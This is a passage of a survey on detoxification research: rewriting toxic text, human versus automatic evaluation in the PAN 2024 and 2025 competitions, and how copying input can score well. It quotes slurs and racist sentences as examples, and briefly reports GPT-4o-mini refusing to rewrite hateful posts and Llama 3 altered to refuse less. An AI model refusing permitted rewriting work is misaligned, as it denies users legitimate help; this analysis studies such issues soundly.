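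However, the workers judged only which rewrite was less toxic and whether either was ungrammatical, not whether either preserved the meaning. One item in their qualifying test concerned the claim that people fail in society because they don't work hard enough. One of the two rewrites blamed bad luck instead, and a worker judging only toxicity has no reason to penalize that change in meaning.

Many of MaRCo's outputs change the message. "Your brother is such a girl!" became "Your brother is such a great guy!", which turns a taunt into a compliment. The phrase "no fats no fems", which rejects fat and feminine people, became "no fats no additives", which seems to be about food. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate and that BERTScore does not measure the non-toxic meaning alone.

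Their main example has a subtler problem. MaRCo changed "white" to "good" in "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person". They consider the racial bias gone and the rest of the meaning intact, but the new sentence still implies that something is wrong with how the listener talks.

### APPDIA and the surrounding conversation

A remark can be hostile solely because of what it replies to. *APPDIA*, by Katherine Atwell, Sabit Hassan and Malihe Alikhani, therefore paired each Reddit comment with the post or comment it answered. The researchers collected comments that a classifier had flagged as offensive and moderators had later removed. Three sociolinguists reviewed about 5,800 of them and rewrote roughly 2,000. They discarded the rest because they were either already inoffensive or impossible to soften without changing the intent, but the paper does not say how many fell into each group.

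The dataset includes some implicit offence, though probably less than the moderators had removed, because the sociolinguists saw only the comments flagged by the classifier, which had been trained on tweets.

Their rewrites sometimes lost the point of the original. A sneering question about what "backward" country someone lives in became "What country do you live in?", which is just a request for information. A call to drag a politician out of his home for a public trial became a call for a public trial. The second rewrite is arguably better because it removes the violence and keeps the political demand.

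The researchers first trained three language models on the pairs. BART and T5 mostly copied their input, and the classifier rated only 45% of BART's outputs and 51% of T5's as inoffensive. DialoGPT, a model built from Reddit conversations, reached 66%, close to the 68% for the sociolinguists' rewrites, but it changed much more of the text. In one case it turned an attack on Republicans into an attack on Democrats.

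To reduce such errors, the researchers added labels for discourse relations, the logical links between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast. Some labels marked links within the comment, and one described how the comment related to the text it answered. With both kinds of label, DialoGPT's word overlap with the original (BLEU) rose from 45.3 to 49.6 and its share of inoffensive outputs rose slightly, from 66.3% to 67.7%, although the two measures do not usually improve together.

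One of the sociolinguists then compared the outputs for 100 comments without knowing which model had produced which, and preferred the version with discourse labels to the plain version by 48 cases to 36 for content and by 40 to 29 overall. Differences this small could easily arise by chance.

The labels may help a model preserve the structure of an argument, but they are unlikely to help much with implicit toxicity, because they name a reply's relation to the earlier post without including the post itself. If "well done" is sarcastic because the post describes a disaster, the model cannot detect the sarcasm.

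### Rewriting hate speech

ParaDeHate, the dataset of GPT-4o-mini rewrites from *LLM in the Loop*, made it possible to train a model specifically on hate speech. All scores below come from automatic metrics.

| Method | Non-toxic | Content similarity | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Delete | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| CondBERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
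| BART, trained on ParaDeHate | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini's own rewrites | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The paper concludes that older methods do poorly on hate speech without suitable training data. Most of them do, but ParaGeDi (2021) matched the new model on toxicity and scored only 0.06 lower on similarity. The similarity scores also cannot be used to tell whether a rewrite dropped a slur or the accusation that went with it.

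In *AEGIS*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the rewriting model more guidance. Their detector marks the harmful phrases in an English, Chinese or Korean text, rates their intensity and identifies the group under attack. A small general-purpose language model then rewrites the text with this information in its prompt. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the results from 1 to 5. In one comparison, the guidance raised the score for meaning from 1.87 to 3.00 but lowered the score for toxicity reduction from 4.37 to 4.00. When the system could also criticise and revise its own output, the scores rose to 3.19 for meaning and 4.66 for toxicity reduction.

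The same study tested two older systems on English hate speech, and its two measures of toxicity disagreed. Gemini gave the ParaDetox model 5.00 for meaning but only 1.53 for toxicity reduction, so the model had apparently left most of the offence in place. DetoxLLM got 3.60 for meaning and 4.90 for toxicity reduction. But the automatic toxicity score was slightly better for ParaDetox (0.34) than for DetoxLLM (0.40), so at least one of the two measures must be badly wrong about these texts.

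Park and colleagues' examples of intended behaviour include a Chinese sentence that calls disabled people "a burden to society", which the system changed to "a part of society". Like MaRCo's rewrite of the taunt about the brother, this rewrite keeps the grammar and most of the words but replaces the claim with a friendly one. If it appeared under the original writer's name, readers would think the writer held a view the writer had just attacked.

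### Coded abuse in Chinese

Chinese internet users can get an insult past a word filter by replacing it with an emoji or with characters that sound the same. A reader who decodes it finds an ordinary insult, which a writer can often soften in the usual way. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 1,556 rewrites that includes both kinds of substitution, along with dialogues. They wanted the rewrites to keep the speaker's anger or frustration, such as a customer's annoyance about a late delivery.

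They removed hate speech and attacks on groups as unsuitable for rewriting, and kept only texts that seemed mildly toxic. Their annotators still discarded 2,856 of the remaining 5,132 texts as too toxic.

The table covers two of the 17 language models tested, all from early 2025 or before. "Words gone" is the share of outputs with none of the toxic words that annotators marked, and "accepted" is the share that a toxicity classifier rated non-toxic. The numbers of texts are calculated from published percentages.

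| Kind of text | Texts | GPT-4o: words gone | GPT-4o: accepted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: words gone | Gemini 2.5 Pro: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 819 | 99% | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| Emoji | 49 | 94% | 76% | 96% | 78% |
| Sound-alike characters | 39 | 97% | 82% | 95% | 67% |
| Dialogue, one turn | 615 | 96% | 80% | 98% | 65% |
| Dialogue, several turns | 34 | 74% | 53% | 97% | 56% |

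In longer dialogues, Gemini removed the marked words from nearly every text, but the classifier still rejected almost half of its outputs. Wang and colleagues explain that toxicity in conversation often builds up over several turns, which would leave hostility after the insults are removed. The classifier may also have rejected harmless rewrites because they resembled toxic originals, since it was trained on sentences from this same dataset. The exact percentages are uncertain because three of the groups had only 34 to 49 texts.

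The researchers also showed people two rewrites, one that kept the speaker's tone and one that was more polite, and asked which better preserved the user's intent while removing toxicity. The rewrite that kept the tone won 79 of 100 comparisons, but the wording of the question favours it, and only six of the 100 texts contained coded abuse.

### Whether the hostility is part of the meaning

Wang and colleagues consider general offensive language the only kind of toxic text suitable for their kind of rewriting. The Amharic team in the 2024 competition likewise treated hate speech as unsuitable. If hostility is part of such a text's meaning, a friendly version changes the message. The system should then decline to rewrite it, or somebody should reply to it. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* evaluates language models that write such replies, known as counter-narratives.

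Other researchers treat toxicity as something that can be removed without changing the content. *CausalDetox* (2026) uses a benchmark of toxic texts, some of them implicitly hateful, and non-toxic paraphrases meant to preserve their semantic content. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead treats hatred as part of the meaning and only open abuse as style. For that study, GPT-4 reworded explicit hate speech more subtly, and the researchers kept 375 texts after manually checking that the hateful meaning and the target were unchanged.

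The examples support rewriting when the speaker has something to say besides the offensive part. One microaggression is a complaint about exams that ends with a homophobic hashtag. MaRCo removed the hashtag and kept the whole complaint. In *APPDIA*, sociolinguists replaced "you're an idiot" with "you're not competent", which keeps a harsh judgement without the abuse.

Rewriting fails when the hostile claim is the whole message. MaRCo changed "It is totally valid to say that black people are inferior" to "It is totally fair to say that some people are wrong". The rewrite lost the subject and the claim along with the racism, but a polite version that kept the meaning would be just as racist as the original.

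*SMARTER* (2025) lists six categories that annotators assigned to 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. Irony often has a criticism behind it that a writer could state plainly, and some grievances contain a factual complaint. But threats and claims that a group is inferior remain threatening or insulting even when worded politely.

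The published scores do not show how often detoxification preserves the content. The evaluations of MaRCo and ParaDeHate used embeddings to measure whether meaning was preserved, and *AEGIS* used both embeddings and a language model's ratings. *APPDIA* had a person judge content, but only for comments that the sociolinguists had already found they could soften.

Declining is also difficult because a system must first recognise the hostility. *LLM in the Loop* describes GPT-4o-mini's refusals to rewrite hateful posts as exaggerated safety behaviour, yet suggests that the posts the model never rewrote may be meaningless or beyond repair. *ToxiREX* (2026) points out that readers can interpret the same text differently, so whether it is implicitly toxic may be a matter of opinion. A system that declines to rewrite contempt would have to decide whether "People like this rarely care about facts"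 is contempt or fair criticism.

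## The nine-language competition of 2024

The PAN competition of 2024 is the largest public comparison of automatic and human scores for detoxification. Dementieva and colleagues, who organised it, scored every entry automatically on 600 texts in each of nine languages. Crowd workers then rated the rewrites of 100 of those texts per language, a total of 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems. According to *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, the only other public dataset of this kind comes from the Russian competition of 2022.

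The organisers had left out most implicit toxicity, which made automatic scoring fairly easy. The automatic scores still differed from the raters' judgements, most sharply on deletion in English.

### The automatic scores and the baselines

The organisers measured style accuracy with a toxicity classifier, which they built by fine-tuning the multilingual language model XLM-R on 5,000 texts per language, half toxic and half neutral. They measured content similarity as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the toxic input and the rewrite, using the multilingual embedding model LaBSE. Instead of a fluency score, they used ChrF, which measures overlap with a human-written reference, because reference-based measures had agreed well with raters in 2022.

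Because ChrF is a factor in the joint score, the score depends heavily on wording. A harmless, faithful and fluent rewrite can still share few character sequences with the single reference. The references score 1.00 because the formula compares each one with itself.

The organisers also entered four baselines. Two are the familiar Duplicate and Delete. The third, back-translation, translates the text into English, rewrites it with the BART model trained on ParaDetox, and translates the result back. The fourth is mT5, a multilingual model that the organisers trained on the 400 pairs per language they had released to the teams.

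During the competition, teams had the scoring program, the toxicity classifier and a public ranking by the automatic joint score. Of the 31 final entries, 17 went on to the human evaluation, which decided the official result. The second entry in the automatic ranking, from the user lmeribal, was not among them.

### What the crowd workers judged

For toxicity, workers saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more offensive text. A rewrite got 1 if they chose the original, 0 if they chose the rewrite and 0.5 if they chose neither. For meaning, they answered yes or no when asked whether the two texts meant the same thing. For fluency, they rated each text by itself as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the rewrite got 1 if its rating was at least as high as the original's and 0 otherwise.

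The question about meaning could be hard to answer with yes or no. In one pair from the task, the original is a complaint about people standing up for "your lying crazy leader who loves himself and nobody else". In the other text, they are "still defending their lying and selfish leader". The second text keeps the lying and the selfishness but drops "crazy" and changes "your" leader to "their" leader.

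The toxicity question was easier to pass than the one in the Russian competition, where workers judged whether the rewrite itself was offensive. In 2024 a rewrite could get full marks for being slightly milder than the original, for example by dropping a swear word but keeping the insult next to it. Nearly every English entry therefore did well on toxicity, with scores from 0.85 to 0.98. Scores for meaning varied more, from 0.63 to 0.98, so the human ranking in English mostly reflects how well the entries preserved meaning.

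Workers had to pass a training round and an exam with at least 65% of answers correct. The 2022 exam required more than 80%. Dementieva and colleagues show settings for some of the English jobs, with three workers assigned to each item, whereas the Russian competition used 10 to 12.

The human joint score also combines its parts differently from the automatic one. Each published figure is the product of the three averages, like the joint scores Dale reported, not the share of rewrites that passed every question.

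### The reversal in English

The table gives the scores for eight English entries, in the order of the human ranking. Entries are named after teams or users, except for the references and the two baselines.

| Entry | STA | Less toxic, human | SIM | Meaning kept, human | ChrF | Joint, automatic | Joint, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 0.911 | 0.965 | 0.790 | 0.94 | 0.542 | 0.407 | 0.907 |
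| mkrisnai | 0.807 | 0.946 | 0.865 | 0.95 | 0.661 | 0.475 | 0.890 |
| Human references | 0.864 | 0.970 | 0.820 | 0.96 | 1.000 | 0.711 | 0.884 |
| SomethingAwful | 0.876 | 0.968 | 0.860 | 0.91 | 0.670 | 0.522 | 0.863 |
| SmurfCat | 0.934 | 0.973 | 0.886 | 0.90 | 0.706 | 0.601 | 0.832 |
| nikita.sushko | 0.851 | 0.971 | 0.892 | 0.76 | 0.710 | 0.552 | 0.701 |
| mT5 | 0.676 | 0.906 | 0.868 | 0.77 | 0.670 | 0.417 | 0.677 |
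| Delete | 0.662 | 0.848 | 0.956 | 0.63 | 0.691 | 0.447 | 0.470 |

Delete had the highest automatic similarity of all 21 English entries (0.956) and the lowest human score for meaning (0.63). The raters' favourite entry came from the team cake, which gave examples of detoxified text to Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The entry's automatic similarity was only 0.790, but raters found the same meaning in 94% of its rewrites.

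The likely cause is that LaBSE compares each rewrite with the toxic input. Removing one word leaves the rest of the sentence identical, so the embedding hardly changes, even when the result, such as "you have proven to be an", has lost the point of the sentence. Kimi reworded more freely, which kept the point but changed the embedding more.

The rank correlation between the automatic and human similarity scores for the 21 English entries, calculated from the published table, is about −0.2. Without the Delete baseline it is close to zero, so that one unusual entry does not fully explain the poor agreement. Fourteen of the 21 entries have automatic similarity scores between 0.849 and 0.892, but their human scores for meaning range from 0.75 to 0.98. The toxicity classifier agreed better with the raters, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

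ChrF lowered cake's position further. Multiplying only the average style accuracy and similarity gives cake 0.72 and Delete 0.63, but Delete has the higher joint score when ChrF is included. The same thing happened in Chinese, where cake had a ChrF of 0.238 and an automatic joint score of 0.086, about half Delete's 0.175. But human raters judged 99% of cake's Chinese rewrites at least as fluent as the originals and gave it 0.838 overall, about twice Delete's 0.426.

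ChrF also fails as a measure of fluency for individual rewrites. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* reports near-zero correlations between ChrF and human fluency ratings in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. These ratings did not vary much. In a training set that combined most of them with the Russian ratings from 2022, Dementieva and colleagues counted 11,295 pairs with a positive fluency label and 984 with a negative one.

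### Did short word lists protect deletion?

Raters in other languages scored deletion much more favorably. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation, calculated from the published figures, between automatic similarity and human meaning scores across all entries in each language.

| Language | Words on Delete's list | Delete: SIM | Delete: meaning kept, human | Delete: less toxic, human | Correlation, all entries |
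|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,390 | 0.956 | 0.63 | 0.848 | −0.2 |
| Russian | 141,000 | 0.971 | 0.75 | 0.743 | 0.6 |
| Spanish | 1,200 | 0.972 | 0.83 | 0.685 | 0.0 |
| Ukrainian | 7,360 | 0.974 | 0.87 | 0.708 | 0.7 |
| Arabic | 430 | 0.974 | 0.92 | 0.750 | 0.8 |
| Hindi | 133 | 0.974 | 0.97 | 0.673 | 0.7 |
| German | 247 | 0.989 | 0.99 | 0.591 | 0.9 |
| Chinese | 3,840 | 0.887 | 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.7 |
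| Amharic | 245 | 0.979 | 1.00 | 0.661 | 0.8 |

One possible explanation is that the short lists missed most of the toxic words. A program that finds nothing to delete returns the input unchanged, and raters will say that the meaning is the same. The four languages with the shortest lists all score at least 0.92 for meaning, and German looks like a clear case. Its list has only 247 words, its automatic similarity is nearly perfect, and its toxicity score of 0.591 is not far above the 0.5 that an unchanged text should get.

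The toxicity scores allow a rough test of this. Suppose that unchanged texts average 0.5, and that no changed text can get more than 1. If u is the share of texts that deletion left unchanged and S is the toxicity score, then

S ≤ 0.5 · u + 1 · (1 − u), and so u ≤ 2 · (1 − S)

For German this gives u ≤ 0.82, so deletion changed at least 18 of the 100 texts. Raters said the meaning was different in only one text, so they rejected at most 1 in 18, or about 6%, of the deletions they saw.

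For English, u ≤ 0.30, so deletion changed between 70 and 100 texts. Raters found a different meaning in 37 of them, or at least 37% of the changed texts. Short lists can therefore explain part of the gap between the languages, but German raters also accepted deletions far more readily than English raters.

Chinese is the clearest counterexample. Its deletion list is longer than the English one and drew partly on the same source as the inputs. According to Dementieva and colleagues' study of the nine-language data, the organisers chose Chinese inputs that each contained one to five words from a list of toxic keywords. Delete's automatic similarity of 0.887 is its lowest in the nine languages, so the program evidently changed a good deal. By the bound, it changed at least 39 texts, and raters again objected to the meaning of only one.

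The kind of word deleted probably matters. The English toxic texts came from Jigsaw, and in ParaDetox common swear words accounted for only 3% of the edits to Jigsaw sentences. Writers mostly edited other words, such as insults, and deleting an insult can remove a sentence's whole predicate. Raters in different languages may also have applied different standards. In Amharic, 13 of the 19 entries scored at least 0.94 for meaning, including one with an automatic similarity of only 0.589. The published scores do not show how much each factor contributed.

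*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* offers some support for the second. The study compared several ways of measuring similarity, rewrite by rewrite, and found that the 2024 method, which compares the rewrite only with the input, agreed best with raters in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. It suggests that raters in these languages may have favoured rewrites that stay close to the source. If so, part of the agreement arises because raters and embeddings both give such rewrites scores that are too high.

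Automatic scores and human ratings also agree more easily when a system fails completely. In German, one team's entry had an automatic similarity of 0.222, and raters judged that 1% of its rewrites kept the original meaning. Almost any measure would put such a system last. No English entry failed this badly, so the automatic score had to separate systems that all worked to some degree.

An automatic similarity score between 0.6 and 0.8 can therefore reflect either free rewording or lost content. The team cake reworded freely in English and Chinese, where its similarity scores were 0.790 and 0.665 and raters scored its meaning preservation at 0.94 and 0.91. It lost content in Arabic and Hindi, where its similarity scores were 0.672 and 0.583 and raters gave it 0.48 and 0.36 for meaning.

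### Half marks for doing nothing

Copying the input should be the worst possible way to detoxify a text, apart from making it more toxic. The human scoring treats it rather generously. Raters who compare a text with an identical one should say that neither is more offensive, which earns 0.5. The meaning is the same and so is the fluency, which earns 1 for each. The joint score of a perfect copier is therefore

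0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5

A system that copied its input unchanged would have outscored the back-translation baseline, which does try to detoxify and averaged 0.411 over the nine languages. It would also have matched the entry from a user called gangopsa (0.500) and finished just behind three other teams, which averaged between 0.513 and 0.524. In Chinese it would have beaten 11 of the 18 systems, including those that came third and fourth overall.

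The organisers did not have raters score Duplicate, but the Chinese outputs of gangopsa's entry are very close to it. The system was meant to find toxic words statistically, mask them and fill the gaps, but these outputs have an automatic similarity to the inputs of 0.999, so it must have changed almost nothing. Raters gave them 0.511 for toxicity and 1.00 for meaning, as the calculation predicts.

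But its fluency score was only 0.730, which brought the joint score down to 0.373. Workers rated the fluency of each text separately, so they could have rated a copy below its original by chance or because of small differences in spacing or punctuation. The joint score was still higher than those of five Chinese entries that had made real changes.

The Amharic entry from mkrisnai, which used GPT-3.5, also left its input nearly unchanged. It had an automatic similarity of 0.946 and human scores of 0.515 for toxicity, 0.99 for meaning and 0.96 for fluency, giving a joint score of 0.489. The same system came second in English, so its average over nine languages combines some of the best rewriting in the competition with output that was barely rewritten.

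Copies scored lower in the automatic evaluation, at least where the classifier worked. Duplicate got 0.061 in English and came last overall with 0.126. In German and Arabic, where the classifier missed more of the toxicity, Duplicate got 0.287 and 0.294. In 2022, when raters judged the rewrite by itself, Duplicate's human joint score was only 0.11.

Some copying in the results was deliberate. On its submission page, PAN told teams that wanted to work on only one language to copy the toxic column for the others. The dkenco entry covered English and Russian, and its automatic scores in the other seven languages are identical to Duplicate's. In the human ranking, those seven languages counted as zero, which gave dkenco an average of 0.119. A score of 0.5 in each of them would have raised the average to 0.508, nearly 0.1 above back-translation.

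The half mark also favours systems that change little. A deletion program with a short word list keeps 0.5 for toxicity on every text it fails to change and loses nothing on meaning or fluency, while a model that rewrites every text risks losing marks on both. Delete beat mT5 in the human ranking, 0.560 to 0.541, and was ahead in Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. Dementieva and colleagues take this as a sign that multilingual models do not understand toxicity equally well in every language, but the scoring also gives Delete an advantage. In all five languages, raters found that mT5 reduced toxicity more often than Delete did.

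### Why the leader changed

SmurfCat won the automatic ranking, and SomethingAwful came sixth. The raters put SomethingAwful first and SmurfCat second.

Both used language models that were current in early 2024. SmurfCat's system was mT0-XL, a multilingual model related to mT5, which the team trained on human-written and translated pairs and then trained again to prefer better rewrites over worse ones. It produced several candidates for each input, and the team kept the best one according to the organisers' toxicity classifier and similarity model. SomethingAwful used a variant of Meta's Llama 3 that its developer had altered to refuse less, with ten examples of detoxification in the prompt. (For Amharic it used mT0-XL instead.)

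The table averages their scores over the nine languages.

| Score | SmurfCat | SomethingAwful |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity, classifier | 0.856 | 0.753 |
| Less toxic than the original, human | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Similarity, automatic | 0.877 | 0.848 |
| Meaning kept, human | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| ChrF | 0.655 | 0.639 |
| Fluency, human | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Joint score, automatic | 0.523 | 0.431 |
| Joint score, human | 0.741 | 0.774 |

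SmurfCat's lead in the automatic evaluation came mainly from the toxicity classifier, which scored its outputs about 14% higher than SomethingAwful's. It led by only about 3% on similarity and 3% on ChrF. The human ratings did not show the same advantage on toxicity. In German, the classifier gave SmurfCat 0.921 and SomethingAwful 0.799, while human raters gave them 0.856 and 0.898.

This is to be expected when a team selects outputs with the same classifier that will later grade them. Some candidates score well because they are less toxic and others because the classifier misjudges them, and selection favours both. Dementieva and colleagues remark that some teams, which they do not name, had concentrated on the public metrics, and that this may have led to overfitting.

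The two measures of toxicity differ, which weakens the comparison. Raters only judged whether a rewrite was milder than its original, so they could not give a system extra credit for a much milder rewrite. SmurfCat may have removed more toxicity than SomethingAwful from texts where both removed some, but it more often failed to make a text milder at all.

Tuning to the metric did much less damage here than in the Russian competition, where the adversarial entry fell from first place to last. SmurfCat stayed near the top and clearly beat SomethingAwful in Ukrainian (0.840 to 0.686). Dementieva and colleagues used SmurfCat's model as a baseline for the 2025 competition, for which they also changed the metrics.

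Another entry, MarSanAI, shows that training on a metric does not always produce a system that exploits it. The system covered only English and Russian and used the organisers' classifier score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This caused no obvious harm. Its English outputs received an unremarkable 0.788 from the classifier. Raters gave them 0.98 for meaning, the highest English score, and ranked the system third in that language.

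SomethingAwful's victory is weak evidence for altering models to refuse less, although the idea is plausible. A refusal is polite but doesn't keep the meaning of the original text, so a model that refuses toxic inputs will score poorly on the meaning question. But the other entries built on Llama 3 scored from 0.516 to 0.708, and they differed in their prompts and examples as well as in the model's willingness to answer. No entry used an unaltered Llama 3 with SomethingAwful's prompt.

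Examples may have been at least as important. One team gave Llama 3 an instruction and no examples. In German, raters judged its rewrites milder than the originals more often than they did SomethingAwful's (0.940 against 0.898), but they judged that only 58% kept the meaning, compared with 99% of SomethingAwful's. Pesaranghader and colleagues had seen the same pattern with GPT-3.5, using automatic scores instead of human raters.

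### How much the rankings agree

Over all nine languages, the two rankings look quite similar. For the 18 systems that raters judged in every language, the rank correlation between the average automatic and human joint scores is 0.89. In German alone it is 0.81, but in Chinese it is 0.25 and in English 0.05. (All four are calculated from the published tables.)

Systems that failed in particular languages seem to raise the correlation between the overall human and automatic averages. Raters judged only 2% of gangopsa's Russian outputs at least as fluent as the originals, and another team's Amharic entry got a human joint score of 0.065. Both also had very low automatic scores. Such failures lower a system's human and automatic averages together, so the two can correlate strongly even if the metric cannot rank the working systems within a language. The 2024 joint score would be almost no help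 to a developer choosing among good English systems.

In Chinese and Hindi, the classifier was unreliable. It gave the human references average non-toxicity scores of 0.266 and 0.367, while raters found them milder than the originals 96% and 98% of the time. As a result, SmurfCat beat the Hindi references on the automatic joint score, 0.355 to 0.298, although raters scored the references much higher than SmurfCat, 0.965 to 0.683.

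The human scores also contain errors. The team nlp_enjoyers trained mT5 on the same pairs as the organisers' baseline, and in several languages the two systems' automatic scores differ by only a few thousandths, so they probably wrote nearly the same rewrites. Their human joint scores should therefore be close. In English they were 0.670 and 0.677, but in Russian the team got 0.502 and the baseline 0.399. The scores also differed by about 0.09 in German, where the baseline was ahead, and in Amharic, where the team was ahead.

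Differences of up to about 0.1 within one language may therefore be due to chance. At the top of the English ranking, cake's score of 0.907 is not reliably better than the references' 0.885. SomethingAwful's overall lead of 0.033 is also less secure than its first place suggests. The difference of 0.31 between cake and Delete in raters' English scores for meaning is well above this range.

Systems also scored above the human references in Spanish, German, Arabic and Russian. Eight systems did so in German, partly because raters judged only 90% of the references to be at least as fluent as the originals. But only five of those eight kept the meaning more often than the references did.

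## New metrics and model judges, 2025 to 2026

For the 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues changed all three parts of the automatic score. They also replaced the crowd workers who judged the rewrites with a language model trained on the workers' 2024 ratings. The new automatic scores match those ratings more closely than the old ones did, but they are also much higher for copied text. A program that returns every toxic text unchanged averaged 0.475 across the nine languages carried over from 2024, up from 0.126 that year.

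### The new formulas

Let x be the toxic input, y the rewrite, r the human-written reference, and p(t) the classifier's probability that a text t is non-toxic. In 2024, style accuracy was simply p(y). *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, whose four authors also helped to organise the 2025 competition, sets out the new version:

- STA = 0 if p(y) < p(x), so a rewrite that looks more toxic than its input gets nothing.
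- STA = 1 if p(y) ≥ p(r), so a rewrite that looks at least as clean as the reference gets full marks.
- STA = p(y) in all other cases.

A rewrite now scores 1 if the classifier rates it at least as highly as the human reference, and otherwise keeps its classifier score. This protects systems when the classifier is wrong about a whole language. In 2024, it gave even the human references in Chinese an average of 0.266. A rewrite also gains nothing by being milder than the reference, so systems have less reason to sacrifice meaning for politeness. The drawback is a sudden jump in the score. If the classifier gave a hypothetical reference 0.60, a rewrite rated 0.59 would score 0.59, but one rated 0.60 would score 1.

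Content similarity now has two parts:

SIM = 0.4 · cos(x, y) + 0.6 · cos(y, r)

The 2024 score used only the cosine similarity between input and output, so a copy of the input scored 1 and the English references averaged 0.82. If c is the similarity between input and reference, the new formula gives a copy 0.4 + 0.6c and the reference 0.6 + 0.4c. When c is 0.82, these are 0.892 and 0.928, which match the published English scores for 2025. References now rank above copies, as they should, but only by 0.2 · (1 − c), or 0.036 here.

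For fluency, the organisers replaced ChrF with XCOMET, a model designed to grade machine translations by comparing each one with its source and a reference translation. The competition used XCOMET-lite, a compressed version small enough for teams to run themselves.

The joint score is still the product of the three scores, averaged over the test set. Dementieva and colleagues report that, unlike in 2024, no team beat the human references on it. The formulas nearly guarantee this result, because a reference scored as a rewrite automatically gets 1 for style and a perfect score on the larger part of similarity.

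### Why a copy scores so well

Copying scored almost the same as back-translation (0.481), which tries to remove the toxicity. In Amharic, copying scored 0.461, higher than GPT-4 (0.412), which the organisers had prompted without examples. It also beat 10 of the 14 teams in that language, including the overall winner. The table compares copying with GPT-4 in three languages.

| Language | Entry | STA | SIM | FL | Joint score |
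|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Copy | 0.730 | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.461 |
| Amharic | GPT-4 | 0.699 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 0.412 |
| Hinglish | Copy | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.773 | 0.419 |
| Hinglish | GPT-4 | 0.816 | 0.530 | 0.754 | 0.333 |
| English | Copy | 0.533 | 0.892 | 0.739 | 0.353 |
| English | GPT-4 | 0.982 | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.708 |

A copy scores high on similarity because it always receives the full 0.4 for matching the input and usually resembles the reference too. No system scored higher than the copy on similarity in any of the fifteen languages.

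XCOMET adds to the problem because it was built to evaluate translations. A correct translation keeps any insult in the source, so there is no particular reason to expect the metric to penalize insults. Copies got a higher fluency score than GPT-4's rewrites in 13 of the 15 languages.

The strangest scores are for style, where unchanged toxic texts in Amharic scored as less toxic than GPT-4's rewrites of them. The rule for zero can produce this result if the classifier is erratic. A rewrite gets zero whenever the classifier mistakenly rates it as more toxic than its input, but a copy always ties with its input and so never triggers the rule.

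That does not explain why copies score so high in absolute terms. Under the published rules, a copy's STA is the classifier's probability that the input is non-toxic, except where the reference appears no less toxic than the input. The organisers selected the texts for being toxic, so the average should be low. Yet copies scored between 0.516 (French and Ukrainian) and 0.744 (Italian), and no entry scored below 0.516 in any language. The scoring seems to have a floor of about 0.5.

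The winning team's paper, *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, prints a different formula. With a single reference it is

STA = ½ · (p(y) + I)

where I is 1 if p(y) ≤ p(r) and 0 otherwise. A copy of a text that looks more toxic than its reference then gets (p(x) + 1) / 2, which can never fall below 0.5. For English, a score of 0.533 would mean that the classifier gave the toxic inputs an average non-toxicity of 0.066, which is believable.

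But the formula can't be quite right as printed. Its inequality gives a rewrite a higher score when it is at least as toxic as the reference, although according to the paper, the formula penalises outputs more toxic than the references. The formula would also give a reference a score of (p(r) + 1) / 2, but the published STA for the references is exactly 1.0 in every language.

Both facts would fit if the style score averaged a comparison with the input, which a tie passes, and a comparison with the reference. A copy of the input would then get about (1 + p(x)) / 2, and a reference would get 1. This is a guess from the published numbers, but if it is right, every copy receives half of the style score because it ties with the input.

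### Two years that cannot be compared

Scores from 2024 and 2025 are on different scales, and a higher figure in 2025 is no evidence of a better system. The organisers' mT0 baseline shows the size of the difference. It is the model that the team SmurfCat had built for the 2024 competition, where SmurfCat's entry averaged 0.523. On the same nine languages and the same inputs, the baseline averaged 0.675 in 2025. (The comparison is slightly rough, since SmurfCat had also chosen the best of several candidates for each text.)

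The score for copying the input unchanged rose even more, so the specially trained model's lead over copying shrank from 0.397 to 0.200, although neither had improved. A reader who saw only the 2025 ranking would think the model was much closer to copying than the 2024 ranking had suggested.

The GemDetox team, listed as ducanhhbtt, ranked first in 2025 with an average score of 0.6852, ahead of MetaDetox at 0.6850. According to *GemDetox*, the system wrote three candidates for each input and kept the one with the highest joint score, calculated with the reference. New messages have no reference, so scores obtained this way overstate how well the system would perform in use.

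### How well the new metric matches the raters

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* cites a 2025 study by Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, as further evidence of a substantial gap between automatic scores and human judgements. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested existing metrics, and others from other areas of language processing, on sentiment transfer and detoxification in English, Hindi and Bengali. They say that metrics for style transfer have received less attention than those for translation or summarisation.

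*Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, which its authors presented at the LREC conference in May 2026, has the widest coverage for detoxification. It uses the 16,600 rated pairs from the 2024 competition and calculates, for each language, how closely each metric follows the raters' scores for individual rewrites. These were its main results:

| What the raters judged | Metric that agreed best | Exceptions |
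|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The new score, with its rules for zero and one | English, where the 2024 classifier alone did slightly better |
| Fluency | XCOMET, in its largest or its compressed version | A minority of languages |
| All three together | The new joint score in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian | Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian |

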